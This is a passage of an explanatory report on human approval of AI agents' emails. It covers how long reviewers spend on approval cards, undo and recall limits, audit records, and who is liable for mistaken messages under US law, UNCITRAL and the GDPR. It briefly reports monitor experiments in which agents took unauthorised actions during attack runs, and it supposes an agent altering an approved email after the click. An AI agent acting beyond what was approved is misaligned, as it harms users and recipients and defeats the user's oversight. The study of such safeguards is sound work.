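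In the consent-ledger study, by contrast, reviewers made better decisions with the two longest displays, even though they found them much more demanding. Average workload scores were 44.3 for the log and 43.0 for the ledger, compared with 27.3 for the short description. But half of the requests the reviewers saw were bad, and these volunteers had set aside about 20 minutes for the task, while Ana has other things to do.

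The participants in Yan's experiment who answered every prompt spent about 8 seconds on each. At four words per second, they could read 32 words in that time, and Ana's note to Tom alone has 36. At the median times in the consent-ledger study, Ana would spend about 22 minutes a month reviewing her 80 emails with a short description, or 44 minutes with the ledger.

Careful review can work if people have time for it. According to *For the record*, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, Ana would spend six hours a month editing her agent's emails, and might prefer to write them herself.

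Software can save some of that attention by blocking clear violations without asking the user. When Hossain and colleagues let their monitor block actions automatically, the share of attack runs in which one agent did something unauthorised fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate runs, down from 104. If Ana has told her agent never to send budgets outside the company, the software can block any attempt to do so.

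Coding agents also reduce permission prompts by running commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage the commands can do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut the number of prompts in its coding tool by 84%. Sandboxing is little help with email, because a message has to leave the sandbox to reach its recipient.

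For the emails that still need Ana's approval, the best compromise on present evidence seems to be a short card that expands only when the software finds something unusual. But the consent-ledger sessions lasted 20 minutes and Yan's lasted 11, so neither study can show whether people would still be reading the card after three months.

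## Undoing a mismatched message and deciding who answers for it

If Ana spots a mistake within seconds of her agent sending an email, she may still be able to stop the email. Later she can sometimes delete the copies, but she can't take back what people have read or saved. People may still disagree about whose mistake it was, and a typical log won't be enough to settle the question.

### What undo, recall and deletion do

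"Undo send" cancels a message during the short time the mail program holds it after the user clicks send. It can't retrieve a message that has already gone out. Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* lists holding times of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, and its *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* gives the default as five.

When an Outlook user recalls an email that has already arrived, Microsoft's servers try to delete the original from each recipient's mailbox. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that they keep trying for up to 24 hours and by default also delete messages the recipient has read, although Outlook's own dialog still says otherwise. They can't delete manually forwarded copies.

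Until recently, recall worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced a version that can reach other organisations on Microsoft 365, and Microsoft (2026) listed it as rolling out on 18 August. The recipient's organisation has to switch it on and add the sender's organisation to its trusted list. If mail went to a Gmail or Proton address, the sender still "can do nothing about it", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026). If Ana's company uses Microsoft 365, she could probably recall her email from Tom's mailbox, but not from Jo's unless the supplier had chosen to trust her company.

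Chat services remove a message after posting it, so other people may see it before it is removed. The limits in this table come from the pages above and from Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024), Slack's *Edit or delete messages* and Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone*.

| Method | Time limit | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail undo | 5 to 30 seconds | Nothing, because the email never left |
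| Slack unsend, desktop only | 15 seconds | Whatever people saw or copied |
| Slack deletion | None stated, but the workspace's owners can restrict it | The same |
| iMessage unsend | 2 minutes | The message itself, on devices with older software |
| Outlook recall | 365 days by default; administrators can set 5 minutes to 10 years | Manual forwards, and copies at organisations that don't allow the recall |

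Slack's unsend also requires the user to have stayed in the conversation with an empty message box. That suits someone who has just typed a message, but not someone whose agent posted in a channel they weren't looking at. Mac, whose agent posted his bank balances to his company's Slack, learned of it from a colleague, so he had presumably missed the 15-second window.

Zulip's *Edit or delete a message*, the help page of another chat service, warns that recipients may have copied a deleted message or received it in an email or phone notification. It suggests changing a leaked password even after deleting the message. Deletion can also attract attention, as in iMessage, where both sides see a note that somebody unsent a message. Apple doesn't let users unsend ordinary text messages.

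### A delay needs the real message on screen

Suppose Ana approved "Send the March budget to Tom?" and her software then shows "Message sent" with an Undo button for five seconds. The button gives her time to cancel the message but doesn't show her the text that was sent. Clicking Undo in Gmail reopens the email as a draft, so she would see the whole text, but she would click it only if she already suspected something.

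Gmail's delay also leaves little time to read the message. At four words per second, Ana's 36-word note takes nine seconds to read and a 250-word email takes just over a minute, twice Gmail's maximum delay. Google describes the feature for users of its website or app. An agent that sends through the programming interface uses neither, so its own software probably has to provide the delay.

A more useful delay would start by fixing the final message:

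```
10:05:12  Ana clicks Allow
10:05:13  the software looks up recipients, files and quoted
          text, saves the finished email and shows all of it:
          "Sending in 60 seconds   [Send now]  [Stop]"
10:06:13  the software sends the saved email
```

The software has to send the saved email, not build a new one at 10:06:13. The delay doesn't help if she puts her phone away after clicking Allow. If a message has an unusual recipient or attachment, requiring a second click seems safer than sending it when the countdown ends.

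### Why "approved" settles nothing

Suppose Tom receives "I'll cut the travel line by Friday" and holds Ana to it. Ana insists that she approved "I can cut the travel line by Friday if you need it". The agent's log contains one line:

```
10:05:12  send_email to tom@example.com: approved by Ana
```

At least four different histories would produce that line.

| What went wrong | Card displayed | Call when approved | Call when executed | Tom's copy |
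|---|---|---|---|---|
| The card used a loose summary | "Offers to look at travel" | "I'll cut" | "I'll cut" | "I'll cut" |
| Ana overlooked the wording | "I'll cut" | "I'll cut" | "I'll cut" | "I'll cut" |
| The agent rewrote the email after the click | "I can cut" | "I can cut" | "I'll cut" | "I'll cut" |
| A faulty connector changed the text | "I can cut" | "I can cut" | "I can cut" | "I'll cut" |

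Ana made the mistake only in the second row. To tell the rows apart, somebody has to have saved all four versions, with times:

```
10:05:03  displayed  the card exactly as drawn, including
                     which parts were folded away
10:05:12  approved   by Ana, with the full call as it stood
10:05:13  executed   the full call that ran
10:05:14  accepted   the mail service's reply and message ID
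10:05:16  delivered  the message in each recipient's mailbox
```

A digest can prove that two of these versions match, but it can't show their contents, so the record needs the text as well. The record should also note whether Ana opened any folded section, since text hidden behind a click is weaker evidence of what she saw than text shown on the card.

The last line is the hardest to fill in, because an acknowledgment from the recipient's server isn't enough. Section 15(f) of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model for US state laws, provides that an acknowledgment establishes receipt but doesn't by itself establish that the content sent matches the content received. The best evidence is Tom's own copy, which a successful recall would delete from his mailbox. Ana should save a copy before she tries. (Recalls don't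 appear in Microsoft's mailbox audit logs, though a mailbox under a litigation hold keeps the recalled message for legal searches.)

The record also has to last until someone discovers the problem. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, cites a security firm's list of 59 incidents involving AI agents. The median incident took 70 days to come to light, so a log deleted after 30 days would often be gone by then. Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, also describes a simulated crisis in which executives couldn't reconstruct what an agent had done because their mock company's audit trails were too sparse.

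Keeping everything reduces people's privacy, since the record contains the full text of their correspondence. If only the provider holds the record, Ana has to get her evidence from the party she may be in a dispute with, so she should be able to download her own copy.

### A mistaken offer under US law

The travel promise is an internal matter between Ana and her manager. The legal question is more pressing when an agent sends a mistaken offer to an outsider. Suppose Ana tells her agent to offer her car to Max for $8,400. The agent's email offers it for $840, and Max replies "Deal."

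Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. The Act applies to business, commercial and governmental dealings between people who have agreed to deal electronically, and an exchange of emails can show that agreement.

Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. Under the official comment, a person's acts include those of an "electronic agent", which it calls a tool of the person. Its example is a computer programmed to order goods when stock runs low. The email to Max is therefore very likely Ana's. But under section 9 the email's effect depends on the circumstances and other law, so attribution alone doesn't mean she has to sell for $840.

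Under Section 14, Ana also can't avoid the contract merely because software chose the number. In an automated transaction, an electronic agent can form a contract with a person, and two agents can form one even if nobody reviewed what they did. According to the drafters' comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine.

It is less clear that her sale counts as automated. The Act defines an automated transaction as one in which an individual doesn't review one or both parties' acts or records in the ordinary course. It similarly defines an electronic agent as acting without a person's review. An agent that asks for confirmation doesn't clearly fit either definition. Ana reviewed the email if she read all of it, but if she read only "Send Max the offer?", she reviewed a description of it. The drafters foresaw in 1999 that software might act autonomously and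 left courts room to adapt, but they didn't address a confirmation that shows something other than the record.

Section 10, on changes and errors in transmission, sounds like the provision Ana needs. It has three parts:

1. If the parties agreed on a security procedure to detect errors, and only one of them used it, that party can avoid an error that the other would have caught by using it too.
2. An individual can avoid the effect of their own error in dealing with *another person's* electronic agent, if that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it.
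3. Everything else falls to other law, including the law of mistake, and to any contract between the parties.

The first part doesn't help, because Ana and Max didn't agree on such a procedure. A check between Ana and her own software wouldn't count. The second part was written for someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a shop's website, but here Ana's own agent made the error, and Max is a person. Even where the second part applies, the individual has to give prompt notice, return or destroy what they received, and not have benefited from it. Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* follows the model's wording closely.

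The comment on the second part describes a confirmation well, though. A shop can protect itself with a screen "setting forth all the information the individual initially approved". "Send Max the offer?" would fall well short of that. But the rule gives an incentive to provide such safeguards only to businesses whose machines deal with the public, not to the company that supplies Ana's agent.

That leaves the law of mistake. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US contract law, one side can escape a contract over a serious mistake about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of it. Max probably had reason to know that $840 was a mistake. If the agent had instead swapped two digits and written $8,040, Max would have had no reason to suspect a mistake, and Ana would probably have to sell unless a court found it unconscionable to enforce the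 contract.

Even at $840, Ana could lose if she bore the risk of the mistake. The *Restatement* puts that risk on someone who knows their information is limited but treats it as sufficient. Ana would therefore be better off if the card showed the wrong price than if it showed none. If it showed none, Max could argue that she knew she hadn't seen the price and clicked anyway.

If Max hasn't accepted yet, Ana should write to him at once to withdraw the offer, as contract law usually allows. Recalling the email is a poor substitute. The drafters' comment on section 15 mentions messages "pulled back" from a mailbox but expressly does not address their effect.

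### The UNCITRAL rule on unexpected actions

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It binds nobody until a country enacts it, but it deals with systems like Ana's more directly. It covers software whose output can't be predicted exactly. UNCITRAL's guide explains that human oversight alone doesn't exclude a system from the definition, so an agent that asks for confirmation can still be covered.

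Article 7 attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties agreed on another procedure. That person can't deny the attribution solely because the result was unexpected. Under Article 8, however, Max can't rely on the offer if Ana could not reasonably have expected it and Max knew, or should have known, that she didn't expect it. Article 8 is optional because some delegates thought existing law was enough.

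Nobody seems to have tested Article 8 on a confirmation screen. These are the likely results for Ana:

| What the card showed | Email offers $840 | Email offers $8,040 |
|---|---|---|
| $8,400 | Good case for Ana | Max can probably rely on the offer |
| The price in the email | Weak case, since she could have read it | Max can probably rely on the offer |
| No price | Arguable | Max can probably rely on the offer |

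Every entry in the right-hand column is the same because Article 8 protects a recipient who had no reason to notice the mismatch. Max never saw the card, so this protection doesn't depend on how misleading the card was.

The parties can also agree on a different rule in advance. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for companies, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, which the European Law Institute has not yet approved. Two companies whose agents trade every day might well want such terms, but Ana and Max wouldn't think to agree on any.

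### When the message contains personal data

Suppose the spreadsheet that Ana's agent forwards to Jo has a hidden sheet of salaries. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version, accidental disclosure of personal data through a security failure is a personal data breach. Ana's approval doesn't change that, because the definition depends on what happened to the data.

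The duties fall mainly on her company, which decides why and how it uses the data:

- Article 33 requires it to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely.
- If the risk is high, Article 34 generally requires it to tell the people affected as well.
- It has to document every breach, including those it doesn't report.

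The 72 hours include weekends, so if the company learns of the email at 5 p.m. on Friday, it has until 5 p.m. on Monday. If the agent's provider handles the data on the company's behalf and discovers the breach first, it has to tell the company without undue delay. (In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting reports to high-risk breaches.)

A quick recall, or a trusted recipient's confirmation that they deleted the file, can reduce the risk and so affect whether the company has to report the breach, but it doesn't undo the breach. The evidence record matters here too, because the company has to work out exactly which data reached whom under a reporting deadline. These rules don't cover purely personal or household activity, so someone who accidentally sends a friend their own bank statement has nothing to report.

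### The user clicked, but the provider drew the card

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided who is responsible when an agent sends something other than what its user approved. The closest US appeals ruling, in a case involving the AI company Perplexity, concerned the federal anti-hacking statute (PYMNTS, *Ninth Circuit Narrows CFAA Reach in Perplexity Agentic Commerce Ruling*, 2026). The court treated the person who directs an agent into a password-protected site as responsible for the access (PYMNTS, *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers*, 2026). That user wanted the access, whereas Ana didn't want to offer her car for $840.

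Courts have also held businesses to what their chatbots tell customers, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). These rulings support holding a company to its agent's emails, but don't show whether the company can recover its loss from the agent's provider. In June, Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) called the question of liability for harm to consumers "wide open".

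There is a reasonable case for holding the user responsible. Ana chose the agent, benefits from it, and is the only person who knew what she meant to send. Recipients can't see her screen, and they couldn't rely on any email if its sender could disown it by blaming software. If users faced none of the consequences, they would also have less reason to read the card.

However, Ana could only approve what the provider let her see. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved far fewer forbidden requests when the screen showed the consequence than when it showed only a short description. Ana can't redesign the card, but the provider can improve it for every user at once and spread the cost of the remaining errors across them.

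Much of the conflict disappears if Ana can be bound to Max and still have a claim against her provider. The Model Law allows for this, since UNCITRAL explains that it leaves any claim against the system's supplier to other law. Whether Ana's claim succeeds may depend on the provider's terms. Software terms commonly disclaim errors and cap damages, though consumer law often limits such clauses. The contracts in Vogel's simulated crisis didn't specify who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake. Vogel also notes that California law now stops companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but Ana would still have to show that the provider did something wrong.

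One fair starting point is to use the evidence record to decide who bears the loss. If the card was accurate and easy to read, Ana should bear it. If the card omitted or misstated something that would have changed her answer, the company that designed the card should. If the message changed after she clicked, whoever ran the software that changed it should. The responsible company might not be the one whose name is on the app, because one firm can supply the model, another the approval screen and a third the mail connector.

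The drawback of this approach is that a provider liable for every omission has a reason to put everything on the card, which would protect the provider better than it would inform Ana. A court would then have to judge whether an ordinary person could have found the price among forty lines of text, and the answer might differ between a laptop and a phone.
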